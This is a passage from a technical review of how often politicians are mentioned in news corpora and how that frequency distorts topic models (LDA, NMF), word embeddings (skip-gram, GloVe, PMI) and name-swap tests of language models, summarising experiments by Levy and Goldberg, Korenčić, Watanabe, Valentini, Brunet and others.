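An extra topic would remove the conflict in this example, but in practice nobody knows the right number of topics, and the model may use the extra one for a third kind of presidential story. Lancichinetti and colleagues suggest that analysts may have to ask for more topics than a corpus has before the small ones separate. In *Rethinking LDA*, Wallach, Mimno and McCallum also consider too many topics less risky than too few, provided the prior lets topics differ in size.

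Even when the right model has the highest likelihood, the software may not find it. Lancichinetti and colleagues estimate that, with 1,000 words per language, there are at least 10³⁰⁰ wrong models that split one language and merge two others. If the merged languages make up a fifth of the corpus, the log-likelihood of these models is only about 2 per cent worse than that of the right one. The researchers ran a standard LDA program on 5,000 artificial documents in ten languages, giving it the correct number of topics. It found the right model in about 20 per cent of runs when the languages were equally common, but in only about 2 per cent when two languages had 30 per cent of the documents each and the other eight had 5 per cent each.

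Changing the data a topic model fits can reduce the influence of how often a subject appears. For each word, Zuo and colleagues list all the words that appear near it anywhere in the corpus, then run LDA on these lists instead of on the documents. A rare subject often has more distinct words than documents. The depot protest in the invented newspaper fills only two articles, but "depot", "timetable", "closure" and dozens of other words would each contribute a list. Frequency still has some influence, since common words have longer lists.

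### What a symmetric prior assumes

The prior in LDA works like a handful of imaginary words added to every document. Its role is easiest to see in Gibbs sampling, a common way to fit the model. The program begins by giving every word in the corpus a random topic. It then goes through the text again and again, usually 1,000 to 3,000 times, and draws a new topic for each word. The chance of drawing topic k is proportional to

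(Mₖ + αₖ) × (Nₖ + β) ÷ (Tₖ + Vβ).

Here Mₖ is the number of other words in the same document that currently have topic k. Nₖ is the number of other occurrences of the same word, anywhere in the corpus, that have topic k. Tₖ is the total number of words with topic k, and V is the vocabulary size. The priors are αₖ and β. Setting αₖ to 0.5 has the same effect as adding half a word to every document's count for topic k.

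The part of the formula with Nₖ and Tₖ measures how much of topic k consists of this word, so a large topic has no automatic advantage there. How common a topic is can affect the result only through Mₖ + αₖ, and with a symmetric prior, αₖ is the same for every topic.

*Distributed Asymmetric Allocation* (Watanabe, 2025) applies a topic model to speeches at the United Nations General Assembly, divided into sentences of about 13 words. In a labelled sample, 43.3 per cent of the sentences concerned security and 3.6 per cent democracy. The model had eight topics, each with a prior of 0.5. Suppose a sentence contains the word "leaders", and none of its other words is currently assigned to either topic. Mₖ + αₖ is then 0.5 for both security and democracy, even though security is twelve times as common in the corpus.

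In a long document, the counts outweigh the prior. If a 400-word speech contains 172 words on security and 14 on democracy, adding 0.5 to each count gives 172.5 and 14.5, a ratio of about twelve to one. A symmetric prior therefore distorts the estimates most in short texts, where the program has few words to count.

A symmetric prior, which treats all topics equally, can increase a small topic's share by adding words from other subjects. With eight topics, the prior expects each to fill 12.5 per cent of a document, which is far too low for security and far too high for democracy. In Watanabe's symmetric model, "peace" was among the top ten words for democracy, but under an asymmetric prior "elections" took its place. An analyst who measured only the topic's share would record that the model had amplified democracy, when it had mislabelled some sentences about peace.

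An asymmetric prior lets α differ between topics, and the program can learn the values from the corpus. Watanabe's version raised α from 0.5 to 0.714 for security and lowered it from 0.5 to 0.420 for democracy. Other things being equal, an ambiguous word that could belong to either topic now goes to security 63 per cent of the time. This makes the model more accurate on average, but the remaining mistakes tend to favour the common topic, so a vaguely worded sentence about democracy is more likely than before to be counted as security.

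An asymmetric prior solves the three-language problem. Under a symmetric prior, each topic has a probability of one third however many documents it contains, so there is no penalty for splitting English into two dialects. If the prior follows the corpus, English has a probability of 0.94 and each dialect has about 0.47. Halving the topic's probability lowers each English document's log probability by ln 2, or 0.69, which is more than the 0.476 it gained from the split. In the example with 1,000 headlines, the correct model now scores 578 higher than the model that splits English, instead of 31 lower.

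An asymmetric prior, however, has almost no effect on whether the president gets separate topics for summits and budgets. The two kinds of story use different vocabulary, and over 400 words that difference easily outweighs the penalty for an additional topic. In articles of that length, the asymmetric prior also lowers the threshold for merging two parties only from 2.6 to 2.5 per cent. Switching to it is sensible, but does not guarantee that a small party will get its own topic.

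LDA also has a prior on the words within topics, β in the formula. Wallach and colleagues advise keeping this one symmetric. If it followed the corpus's word frequencies, every topic would start out resembling the whole corpus, and "president" would start with a higher probability than most words, even in topics unrelated to politics.

### Why frequency cancels in word vectors

Skip-gram, the word2vec scheme that predicts neighbours from a word, normally uses a shortcut called negative sampling. The program gives every word two vectors, one for when it is the centre word and one for when it is a neighbour. For each real pair in the text, such as "president" and "minister", it makes k false pairs by combining "president" with words drawn at random. It then adjusts the vectors to raise the real pair's score and lower the false pairs' scores. A pair's score is the sum of the products of the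 two vectors' matching entries.

Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where this process would settle. The ideal score for a word w and a neighbour c is

PMI(w, c) − ln k.

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than chance predicts:

PMI(w, c) = ln [(pairs of w and c × all pairs) ÷ (pairs with w × pairs with c)].

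The result follows from a balance between real and false pairs. Suppose "president" and "minister" would occur together 100 times by chance but actually do so 300 times. If k is 5, the program trains on 300 real pairs and about 500 false ones. The upward and downward adjustments cancel when the score equals ln(300/500), or −0.51, which equals ln 3 − ln 5, the PMI minus the constant.

A word's frequency cancels out of PMI because it occurs in both the numerator and the denominator. PMI compares how common "minister" is among the neighbours of "president" with how common it is in the corpus overall. If the newspaper printed twice as many articles about the president, with the same mix of words, the number of pairs joining "president" and "minister" would double, and so would the total number of pairs containing "president". PMI would stay the same, as long as the extra articles did not noticeably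 change the overall frequency of "minister". With unlimited text, a backbencher and a president who always appeared among the same words in the same proportions would get the same vector.

Real vectors only approximate this result. The proof assumes that every pair of words can reach its ideal score independently of the others, which would take a very large number of dimensions. Levy and Goldberg trained skip-gram on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia with k set to 5. With 500 dimensions, the vectors missed the best possible value of the training objective by 36 per cent, and with 1,000 dimensions by 7 per cent. In *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form*, Kenyon-Dean (2019) derives the same link to PMI without assuming unlimited dimensions, and finds that GloVe, another widely used method, also approximates a variant of PMI.

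The formula also describes the score between a name and its neighbours, but researchers usually compare one name's vector with another's. Levy and Goldberg say they know of no formal proof that skip-gram gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts, although in practice it does. PMI is therefore a good guide to what a vector depends on, but it doesn't give the cosine similarity between two politicians' vectors.

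### A hundred mentions against a hundred thousand

*Understand Functionality and Dimensionality of Vector Embeddings* (Yin, 2018) describes the table of word pairs from a finite corpus as a noisy copy of the table an infinitely long corpus would give. The noise is much worse for rare names.

Suppose the program counts ten neighbouring words for each mention of a politician, and that "bribe" makes up one in 10,000 words of the corpus. A president has 100,000 mentions and a backbencher has 100. Neither has any connection with bribery, so the true PMI is zero for both. We would expect "bribe" to appear by chance 100 times among the president's million neighbours and 0.1 times among the backbencher's 1,000.

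If each neighbour were an independent draw, the president's count would nearly always fall between 80 and 120, which gives a PMI between −0.22 and +0.18. The backbencher's count has to be a whole number, so the estimate can't come close to the truth:

| Times "bribe" occurs near the backbencher | Probability | Estimated PMI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | Minus infinity |
| 1 | 9.0% | ln 10 = 2.3 |
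| 2 or more | 0.5% | ln 20 = 3.0 or more |

A single article that mentions a bribe near the backbencher's name makes the association look ten times as strong as chance would predict. The two may appear together only because the backbencher was asking a question about someone else's bribe.

The same thing happens with other words. If 5,000 words were each as rare as "bribe" and together made up half the corpus, about 475 of them would occur near the backbencher at least once, and each of those would appear to have a PMI of at least 2.3. The other 4,500 or so would appear never to occur with the name. All 5,000 would occur near the president, most of them about as often as chance predicts.

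Counts from real news are less reliable than counts from independent draws, because words come in bursts. An article about a bribery trial uses "bribery" repeatedly, and if it names the backbencher three times, it can easily produce three pairs. The PMI is then ln 30, or 3.4, but all the evidence for it still comes from a single article. The number of separate articles is therefore a better guide to a vector's reliability than the number of mentions.

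Common words are less of a problem. If "government" makes up one in 100 words, it would be expected to occur near the backbencher's name ten times by chance, and the count will usually be between 7 and 13. A hundred mentions may therefore be enough for the vector to place the name among politicians, but far too few to show what sets this politician apart from the others. Using a list of words also helps. Twenty-five words as rare as "bribe" would together occur near the name 2.5 times on average, compared with 0.1 for "bribe" alone, but a count that small still varies greatly by chance.

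A skip-gram vector summarises thousands of associations in a few hundred dimensions, so it does not reproduce every chance pairing in the table of word pairs. Yin shows that using fewer dimensions removes some noise but also loses some real information. This loss is uneven because, as Levy and Goldberg point out, an error counts for more in training when the pair is frequent. With k at 5, the pair of "president" and "bribe" contributes about 100 real and 500 false examples. The backbencher's pair contributes on average 0.1 real and 0.5 false examples, so an error of the same size matters about a thousandth as much. When there are too few dimensions to fit every pair accurately, the vectors lose accuracy on the backbencher first.

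Researchers who calculate PMI directly from counts often introduce a further distortion by replacing all negative values with zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. In the example, this gives the backbencher an average PMI of about 0.22 with "bribe" and the president about 0.04, although the true value for both is zero. The rare name seems to have more associations of every kind, with "honest" as well as with "bribe". Researchers can check for these false associations by shuffling the words of a corpus, which keeps the words' frequencies but destroys their real associations.

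### Cut-offs, false pairs and training steps

Frequency also affects the results through the program's settings. In *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, Levy, Goldberg and Dagan found that such settings explain much of the advantage that word embeddings seemed to have over older counting methods.

The bluntest setting is the minimum count, which Levy and Goldberg set at 100 for their Wikipedia corpus. At that level, the backbencher's colleague with 99 mentions would get no vector. The cut-off also removes rare neighbouring words. A local politician may be best known for a particular hospital or village, and if its name falls below the minimum, the politician's vector loses the words that distinguish it from others.

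The standard program makes false pairs by drawing words at random in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 0.75, so a name that is 1,000 times as common as another is drawn only about 178 times as often. Relative to its actual frequency, the rarer name therefore appears in false pairs 5.6 times as often as the common one. This lowers every word's score with a rare neighbour, by 1.7 if the neighbour is 1,000 times rarer, so frequency no longer cancels completely.

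The setting's adjustment depends only on the neighbour, so it lowers the president's score with "bribe" by exactly as much as the backbencher's. The difference between their scores with the same word stays the same, so the setting does not push an obscure politician towards unpleasant words. It does make a difference when a politician's name is itself the neighbour, for example when an analyst compares how strongly "budget" is associated with each of two names.

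Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Negative Sampling for Word Representation using Self-embedded Features*, explain why programs draw common words so often. Each false pair changes the vectors by an amount proportional to the probability that the model currently gives to the pair being real. This probability is 0.5 at a score of 0 but below 0.01 at a score of −5, where the pair changes almost nothing. Most words in a vocabulary are rare, and the model soon learns to give them low scores as neighbours, so drawing all words equally would waste most of the training on pairs that barely change the vectors. Chen and colleagues add that frequency is a crude guide, since a common word may still be irrelevant to the word at the centre.

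Finally, frequent names receive more training. With ten neighbours per mention and five false pairs for each real one, a single pass through the corpus uses six million pairs to adjust the president's vector and 6,000 to adjust the backbencher's. The arbitrary starting numbers may still influence the backbencher's vector when training stops. More passes through the corpus reduce this problem, but the program reads the same 100 mentions each time, so only new text about the backbencher can reduce the sampling error.

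### A stable vector can be an unfavourable one

Researchers can check what the mathematics predicts by dividing an archive in half and training a model on each part. The nearest neighbours should be nearly the same in both models for the president but rather different for the backbencher. If researchers rank hundreds of politicians by how close their names are to words about corruption, obscure names should crowd both ends of the list, because noise produces extreme values in both directions. The names closest to those words should therefore include people about whom the corpus contains very little evidence.

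Frequent mentions make a model more likely to learn a politician's reputation, which helps politicians with good reputations and hurts those with bad ones, so a frequent name will not necessarily have a more favourable vector. Suppose each politician's underlying rate of appearing near "bribe" is three times what chance predicts. The president's count will be about 300, which gives a PMI close to ln 3, or 1.1. The backbencher's expected count is 0.3, so the word has a 74 per cent chance of never appearing near the name. The model learns the president's bad reputation reliably but will probably not learn the backbencher's.

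Prominence may still correlate with pleasant or unpleasant words, but because of what the articles say. Skip-gram would reflect the warmer tone of French newspapers towards new ministers as readily as the bad news about the government on Danish radio. To test whether frequency itself has an effect, researchers have to vary the number of mentions while keeping the surrounding words the same.

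## Experiments that change or label the corpus

Newspapers usually mention prominent politicians more often than obscure ones, and also say different things about them. Experiments can separate these two differences. Some researchers change a corpus by deleting articles, copying them, shuffling the words or inserting invented ones, and then retrain the model. Others use text that people have already labelled by topic, and check the model's output against those labels. Hardly any of these experiments used politicians' names, and some used no news at all, so applying each result to surnames in newspapers requires judgement.

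### Which topics a model finds

A model with too few topics should merge or miss the small ones. In *A Topic Coverage Approach to Evaluation of Topic Models*, Korenčić, Ristov and colleagues (2021) measured how many topics models miss in political news. Their corpus contained 24,532 texts that popular American news sites published over three months. Researchers on an earlier project had fitted topic models to the same texts and kept the topics they could interpret, which gave 133 reference topics. Korenčić and colleagues fitted 100 new models and calculated each one's topic recovery, the share of reference topics that it found.

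A model's topic counted as a match only if it had the same specific meaning as the reference topic. Three trained annotators judged 300 pairs of topics, and a classifier learned from their judgements to match the rest. The classifier had an F1 score of 0.84, close to the 0.85 for one annotator predicting the verdict of the other two.

The study compared four models. Two were versions of LDA, one with a symmetric prior and one with an asymmetric prior learned from the corpus. The third, non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), approximates the table of word counts as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. The fourth, PYP, is based on the Pitman–Yor process and infers the number of topics from the data, up to a maximum of 300 in this study. The columns below divide the reference topics into four groups by size, meaning the number of articles that devote at least a tenth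 of their text to the topic.

| Model | Up to 67 articles | 67–112 | 112–167 | 167–437 | All topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA, 50 topics | 0% | 1% | 14% | 40% | 14% |
| LDA, 100 topics | 6% | 14% | 45% | 57% | 31% |
| LDA, 200 topics | 34% | 40% | 64% | 49% | 47% |
| LDA with asymmetric prior, 200 topics | 34% | 34% | 60% | 39% | 42% |
| NMF, 100 topics | 15% | 30% | 65% | 48% | 40% |
| NMF, 200 topics | 50% | 54% | 73% | 40% | 54% |
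| PYP, up to 300 topics | 65% | 55% | 79% | 56% | 64% |

LDA with 50 topics found 40 per cent of the largest topics and none of the smallest. With 200 topics, it found a third of the smallest, a group that includes the war in Yemen. The asymmetric prior did not help LDA find small topics, which is consistent with the calculation that priors have little effect in articles of normal length.

When the number of topics rose from 100 to 200, recovery of the largest topics fell from 57 to 49 per cent for LDA and from 48 to 40 per cent for NMF. This is most likely because the bigger models split large subjects into parts, none of which matched the whole. An analyst who wants to measure both the president's total coverage and a minor party's may therefore need to use two models or add together several topics about the president.

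Bigger models also produce more junk topics. Korenčić and colleagues report many that consist of random words or fuse two subjects, and suggest that analysts inspect the most coherent topics first. Their results only weakly support this advice. Across 13,500 topics from the news models, the correlation between a topic's coherence and whether it matched a reference topic ranged from −0.06 to 0.35, depending on how they measured coherence. Some coherent topics may have been real subjects missing from the reference list, which would lower the correlation. Even so, an analyst who discards the least coherent topics could easily discard one about a small party.

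The test was also fairly easy because the reference topics came from earlier topic models. The list omits subjects too small for any of those models to isolate, so missing one does not lower a model's score. Models therefore probably recover rarely covered actors less often than the table suggests.

The study separates concrete topics (people, countries, organisations and events) from abstract ones, but does not report results for politicians. PYP found 80 per cent of the concrete topics and 47 per cent of the abstract ones, and NMF with 200 topics found 71 and 37 per cent. Korenčić and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because concrete subjects are more common in news. Proper names may also help, since they give a topic words that few others share. An analyst using such a model is therefore more likely to find a topic about a person or an event than one about an abstract issue.

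### Making topics unequal, and correcting for it

Researchers can also create an imbalance on purpose. Ma, Du and colleagues (2022), in *A Rare Topic Discovery Model for Short Texts*, took web search snippets already labelled with one of eight subjects and kept 300 for each of four subjects but only 20 for each of the other four. They compared LDA with the word-network model of Zuo and colleagues, which runs LDA on lists of neighbouring words, and with their own variant. The variant weights each word pair by PMI and drops pairs that occur together no more often than chance predicts.

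On the rare subjects, LDA scored 0.750 for purity, the share of texts that belong to the main subject of their cluster. The original word-network model scored 0.725 and the PMI variant 0.963. Lists of neighbours therefore helped with rare subjects only when PMI reduced the influence of common words. Purity does not penalise a model for splitting a subject between clusters, but the PMI variant also beat LDA on a second measure that accounts for splitting, by 0.890 to 0.645.

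The variant did worse than LDA on everything else. Its purity over all eight subjects was 0.686, against 0.703 for LDA, and it scored 0.721 against 0.793 on a collection of Google News headlines and snippets that had not been deliberately unbalanced. Ma and colleagues attribute this to lost information about the large topics. The rare subjects amounted to only 80 snippets. A minor party is a harder case than subjects such as health and sport, which have their own vocabularies, because it shares most of its vocabulary with the major parties.

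Watanabe tested a different correction on United Nations speeches, using a prior that adjusts to the size of each topic. Watanabe trained the model on 441,557 sentences and tested it on 2,649 others with known topics. Six topics each had seed words, such as words beginning with "elect" for democracy, and two more topics collected generic vocabulary. The full model raised the F1 score by 0.21.

That gain came from combining an adjusted prior with sequential sampling, in which the topics of one sentence influence those of the next. Adjusting the prior made little or no difference without sequential sampling. With strong sequential sampling, adjusting the prior raised F1 from 0.57 to 0.68, about half of the total gain. F1 rose for both common and rare topics, by 0.15 for security, the largest, and by 0.09 for democracy, the smallest.

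Depending on the strength of the adjustment, the same program can roughly halve the largest topic's share or nearly double it. With equal priors and strong sequential sampling, the model assigned 19.6 per cent of the corpus to security. That share was 36.1 per cent at a strength of 0.4 and 79.0 per cent at 0.9. Security made up 43.3 per cent of the labelled sentences, so the amplification ratios are about 0.45, 0.83 and 1.82. These ratios are rough, because the model has two generic topics that the labels lack. Watanabe recommends a strength between 0.1 and 0.3 with strong sequential sampling, because accuracy fell sharply above that.

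The choice of prior also changed the historical conclusions. With equal priors, security and development were about equally common from 1991 to 2005. In the adjusted model, security was clearly more common, with large rises around the Kosovo war, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Arab Spring. Watanabe considers this more plausible, and it probably is. But anyone who expects wars to dominate the speeches would prefer a model that gives security a larger share, so accuracy on labelled sentences is better evidence.

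The test used single sentences from diplomatic speeches, not news, so the result should apply best to headlines and social media posts. The American news study, in which an asymmetric prior brought no improvement, is a better guide for full articles. Watanabe also clustered document vectors from Doc2Vec, which matched LDA with equal priors on only two of the six topics. Newer methods such as BERTopic use much better vectors, so that comparison is weak evidence about them.

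### Missing and repeated articles

Topic models can change when a corpus loses even a few documents. *Topic Modelling of Empirical Text Corpora* (2018) describes an experiment in which researchers removed between 50 and 1,000 random documents from a collection and refitted LDA each time. The topics differed considerably from the original ones even when only a small fraction of the documents was missing. Part of the difference may come from LDA's random starting point, since two runs on identical text also give different topics. Researchers who remove a politician's articles to measure what they contribute to a model would therefore have to compare the resulting change with the variation between repeated runs on the full corpus.

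Repetition is at least as common a problem in news archives as loss. Newspapers reprint agency reports, so a single account of a minister's speech can enter a corpus dozens of times. In *Quantifying the Effects of Text Duplication on Semantic Models*, Schofield, Thompson and Mimno (2017) removed the existing repetition from 25,000 *New York Times* articles and 25,000 Spanish-language Reuters reports, then added duplicates. They copied whole articles in some versions of the corpus and put the same passage at the start of many different articles in others.

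Moderate copying did little harm to LDA. The model predicted the words of the copied articles better, and its predictions for the other articles barely worsened as long as the researchers copied less than a tenth of the collection. In a smaller corpus of 2,500 articles, repeating one article hundreds of times had little effect on the rest, because LDA put all the copies in a single topic. The damage became clear at 4,096 copies, when the repeated article outnumbered all the others combined.

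Copying many different articles caused more trouble, because their words made up a substantial part of the top-word lists in a model with 80 topics. Schofield and colleagues also added a passage of Latin filler to a tenth of the articles. It occupied a single topic in models with up to 40 topics and about three in a model with 320. A passage from another news article was harder for the model to isolate because it shared vocabulary with the rest. Most syndicated political copy shares vocabulary in the same way, so a widely reprinted report on the budget would probably blend into the budget topic and raise the probability of every politician it names.

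Coherence scores may not reveal the problem. Schofield and colleagues warn that the scores can improve when a topic merely reproduces one article, because the words in an article usually belong together. Whether the copies are a fault depends on the question being studied. If 40 newspapers print the same report, counting every copy helps measure what readers saw, but it overcounts one reporter's decision about whom to quote.

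The experiment did not include word2vec, but the arithmetic of PMI indicates how reprinting would affect it. The backbencher with 100 mentions, one of them near the word "bribe", had a PMI of 2.3 with that word. If the article containing that mention names the backbencher only once and 19 other newspapers reprint it, the name has 119 mentions, 20 of them near "bribe", and the PMI rises to 5.1, although the evidence is still a single article. Reprinting can also bring a name into the vocabulary. The organiser of the depot protest, whom the invented newspaper named three times, would pass a minimum count of five if one other paper ran the same two articles.

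*Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) cites earlier findings that duplicates also lower the performance of large language models and create privacy risks. Developers therefore remove exact and near-exact copies, but this may not be enough for the most capable models. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) altered 1,000 web texts by translating them, dropping words or changing characters, and calculated how training on each version would adjust a model's parameters. The adjustments depended mostly on surface features such as the text's language in weaker models, but a text and its translation produced similar adjustments in more capable ones.

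By that logic, as models improve, ten newspapers' rewritten versions of one agency report would act more like ten exact copies, and the models would give more weight to the politicians in it. Nobody has tested this on news. Kazdan and colleagues used educational web pages, and when they trained models to measure the harm from repetition, they used exact copies because their models were too small to treat rewritten ones as duplicates. In those runs, repetition harmed larger models more than smaller ones.

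### The same contexts at different frequencies

With unlimited text and dimensions, two names that appeared among the same words would get the same vector, however often each occurred. Wilson and Schakel (2015), in *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, tested what happens with limited text and 100 dimensions. In 482 million words of Wikipedia, they replaced every "protestant" with one of a series of invented words, using the first for about half of the occurrences, the second for a quarter, the third for an eighth and so on. All the invented words shared the contexts of "protestant", but the most common occurred about 6,700 times and the rarest one they analysed about 210 times. They did the same with eight other words, including "lawsuit", "squad" and "the", then trained the version of word2vec that predicts a word from its neighbours.

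The vectors differed in both length and direction. Length rose roughly in proportion to frequency. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, and it fell as the difference in frequency between two versions of a word grew.

Frequency has a systematic effect on a vector's direction, beyond what sampling error can explain. The vector of the rarest version resembled those of the other rare versions more than that of the most common version. If rare versions just had noisier copies of the true vector, the rarest should have been closest to the most common, which has the least noise. Under the same conditions, a minister with 6,700 mentions and a backbencher with 210 would get different vectors even if reporters wrote about them in the same terms.

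In a second experiment, Wilson and Schakel kept the frequency constant and moved a growing share of each invented word's occurrences to random places in the corpus. The vectors became shorter, but their direction changed only moderately until all the occurrences were random. The nearest political equivalent is a politician who shares a surname with many unrelated people. The result suggests that a fair number of irrelevant mentions need not badly distort the politician's vector, although mentions of the other people would not be random and could shift it in a particular direction.

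Wilson and Schakel turned off the step that usually skips very common words, to make the influence of frequency easier to see. Their results could therefore exaggerate that influence under ordinary settings, and they tested only one combination of settings.

### Similarity in shuffled text

Later experiments covered far more settings. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) shuffled all the words in the English Wikipedia. This destroyed every real association between words, so a measure that captured only meaning should give all pairs of words the same average similarity.

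Instead, pairs of common words had high similarity, especially when the words occurred about 10,000 times or more. This was true of skip-gram, GloVe and FastText, a relative of word2vec that also uses fragments of words. Similarity depended on frequency in all 78 combinations of method and settings that the researchers tried. Changing the number of false pairs, or how the program draws them, made no reliable difference.

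The proposed explanation is that the neighbours of a common word in shuffled text are a large sample of the whole vocabulary, so all common words have almost the same neighbours and their vectors depend on little except frequency. Rare words each have a few erratic neighbours, so their vectors scatter. In embeddings trained on real news, the vectors for the names of two heads of government may be close together partly because both names are common. The effect should be weaker than in shuffled text because real contexts also shape the vectors, but the experiment does not measure how much weaker.

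Valentini and colleagues then tested how word frequency affects a measured bias. They scored each of several thousand words by its cosine similarity to "she" minus its cosine similarity to "he". The original Wikipedia corpus contains "he" about 11.8 million times and "she" about 3.5 million times. They randomly deleted sentences containing "he" to reduce its count to a million, then 100,000, then 10,000, without changing the mix of contexts it appeared in.

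The scores changed anyway, in a different way for each method:

- **GloVe:** common words moved towards whichever pronoun was more common, and rare words towards the rarer one. Once "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" could appear more female than "hostess", and "lioness" more male than "wrestler".
- **FastText:** words of all frequencies moved towards "she" as "he" became rarer, until the average score in every frequency group was female.
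- **Skip-gram:** only the very common words moved noticeably.

The researchers also copied sentences to make one word more common in the pairs "african"/"european" and "rich"/"poor", and got similar results. Both the sign of a score and the ranking of words could change.

Comparing two parties raises the same problem. Suppose an archive mentions the governing party a million times and a small party 10,000 times, and an analyst asks which is closer to "corruption". With GloVe, the answer could depend on how common the word "corruption" is, even if the newspaper connected both parties with it equally. Skip-gram appears safer, but only for words that are not among the most common. None of these tests used party names, but they show that although frequency cancels out in PMI, it does not cancel out in the cosines that researchers usually report.

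A companion study, *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023), kept the same gender words and examined how the score varies with the frequency of the word being scored. In pretrained skip-gram vectors from Google News, the 100 most common words leaned strongly male, which could reflect the content of the news. But common words also leaned male when the researchers trained skip-gram and GloVe on five shuffled copies of Wikipedia, and the effect was large for words with more than about 10,000 occurrences. Shuffled text contains no stereotypes, so the method itself must have produced this lean. The proposed cause is that male words such as "he" and "his" are more common than female ones, and common words end up close to other common words.

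The same mechanism could distort tests that compare how close a politician's name is to pleasant and unpleasant words. If the pleasant words on the list are more common in the newspaper than the unpleasant ones, a president's name could score better than a backbencher's even though the newspaper describes both in the same way. The president's name could score worse if the unpleasant words are more common.

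Valentini and colleagues also calculated the score directly from PMI, as the logarithm of how much more often a word occurs near female words than near male ones. This version leaned slightly male at all frequencies but did not clearly depend on frequency. Its scores for rare words varied widely, as expected from such small counts. PMI also misses indirect associations. If a newspaper calls a politician "crooked", that doesn't affect a PMI score based on "corrupt", whereas an embedding can connect the two words. For an obscure politician, researchers must therefore choose between PMI, which has a large random error, and embeddings, which have a systematic error of unknown size.

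The study also separates how often a text mentions men and women from how it portrays them. Writing "he" three times as often as "she" is an imbalance in itself, which anyone can measure by counting. But an association test that responds to frequency may register this unequal coverage as unequal portrayal. The same could happen when comparing a governing party with a small one.

### Removing a few articles from the *New York Times*

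In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet and colleagues changed a corpus of about 1.41 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. They used an association test that compares how close science and arts words are to male and female words. Before the changes, the effect size was 1.14, which means that science words were closer to male words than arts words were.

The researchers derived a formula that estimates how much the score would change without a given article, because retraining the model without each article in turn would have taken far too long. They used the formula to choose the articles that contributed most to the score, then checked the estimate by training five new GloVe models without those articles. Across all their tests, the predicted scores explained at least 98.5 per cent of the variation in the actual ones.

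Removing 1,000 chosen articles, 0.07 per cent of the total, reversed the score, so that arts words were closer to the male words. Removing 10,000 random articles made no significant difference in any of six attempts. The choice of articles also affected word2vec, whose effect size fell from 1.35 to 0.11 when it was trained without the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the GloVe score.

This was a search for the 1,000 articles whose removal would do the most damage, and no archive would lose exactly those by accident. But gaps in real archives are seldom random either. A database may lack a newspaper's science pages or all of one news agency's articles, and the effect of such a gap could fall anywhere between the two results.

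Most of the influential articles were obviously related to the test. They included obituaries of male astronomers and a report on the obstacles facing women in astronomy. Many contained "astronomy" or "hers", each the rarest word in its list. Rare words generally moved the most, and the logarithm of a word's frequency explained 83 per cent of the variation in how far its relative position shifted. Some of the influential articles contained none of the listed science or arts words, only related ones. An article could therefore change a politician's score without naming the politician, for example by changing the vectors of the pleasant and unpleasant words.

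Politicians' surnames are likely to be among the rare words in any such test, and the test gives each name equal weight. If one set contains a president with 100,000 mentions and three backbenchers with 100 each, the backbenchers determine three quarters of the set's average, even though their vectors may depend on a few dozen articles. A few articles can change the result more in a small corpus. Brunet and colleagues reduced the effect size by 40 per cent by removing ten articles from a collection of 29,344 from the Simple English Wikipedia. A regional newspaper's politics archive could easily be that small.

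Scores also vary when the corpus stays the same. Ten models trained on the same *New York Times* articles, with different random starting values, gave effect sizes with a standard deviation of 0.12. Removing a typical article has a far smaller effect, so the researchers removed articles in groups and averaged over several models. Someone who trained one model with a story about a backbencher and one without it could not tell whether the story or the starting values had changed the score.

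## Tests of politicians' names in trained models

Retraining a model shows what a set of articles contributed to it, but retraining a large model is expensive, and outsiders cannot retrain a commercial one. A name-swap test requires only the finished model. The researcher changes only the name in a text and records how the output changes. Unlike association tests, which compare vectors, a name-swap test measures something a user would see, such as a sentiment label or a summary.

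*Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu, 2025) gives the example "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict." A reliable classifier should assign X the same sentiment label whichever politician's name replaces the letter. If the label is positive for one name and neutral for another, the name must have caused the difference.

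This reasoning assumes that the rest of the text fits either name. "US President X" does not fit the mayor of a Danish town, and a model may respond to the contradiction instead of the person. The correct label must also be clear from the text without the name. "X's speech was what everyone expected" could be praise or criticism depending on who X is, so a model that changes its label with the name may be responding reasonably to relevant information.

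Even a valid test measures everything the model has learned about a name at once, including the person's party, gender, nationality, conduct and fame. To isolate prominence, researchers would need to compare politicians who are alike except in how often the training text mentions them. The main studies of politicians' names were not designed to make this comparison.

### "Donald" in GPT-2

The first tests used small language models that are now obsolete. In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) prompted several of them with first names and looked at the most probable next word according to each model. The most striking results came from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and had trained on web pages, including news. After "Donald" alone, the largest version gave "Trump" a probability of 70.8 per cent. The probability was 99 per cent after "A new report from CNN says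 that Donald", and still 34.1 per cent after "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Donald", where nothing else suggests a politician.

Shwartz and colleagues also list how often American media mentioned each person and how common the first name is in the US census.

| | Media mentions | Rank of first name | Probability of surname after first name alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 2,844,894 | 15 | 70.8% |
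| Hillary Clinton | 373,952 | 788 | 80.9% |
| Robert Mueller | 322,466 | 3 | At most 2.1% |
| Bernie Sanders | 97,104 | 757 | 66.8% |
| Elizabeth Warren | 58,370 | 5 | At most 4.7% |
| Marco Rubio | 56,224 | 363 | 15.2% |

The media mentioned Robert Mueller, who led the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election, more than three times as often as Bernie Sanders. But there are many famous Roberts and few famous Bernies, so the number of mentions matters less than the person's share of all mentions of that first name. Donald Trump is the exception, with enough coverage to dominate a common name.

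The training text mattered too. After the CNN prompt, GPT-2 produced the right surname for 62 per cent of a list of people in the news. A model trained on Wikipedia did so for 18 per cent and one trained on fiction for 7 per cent, although these models also differed in design.

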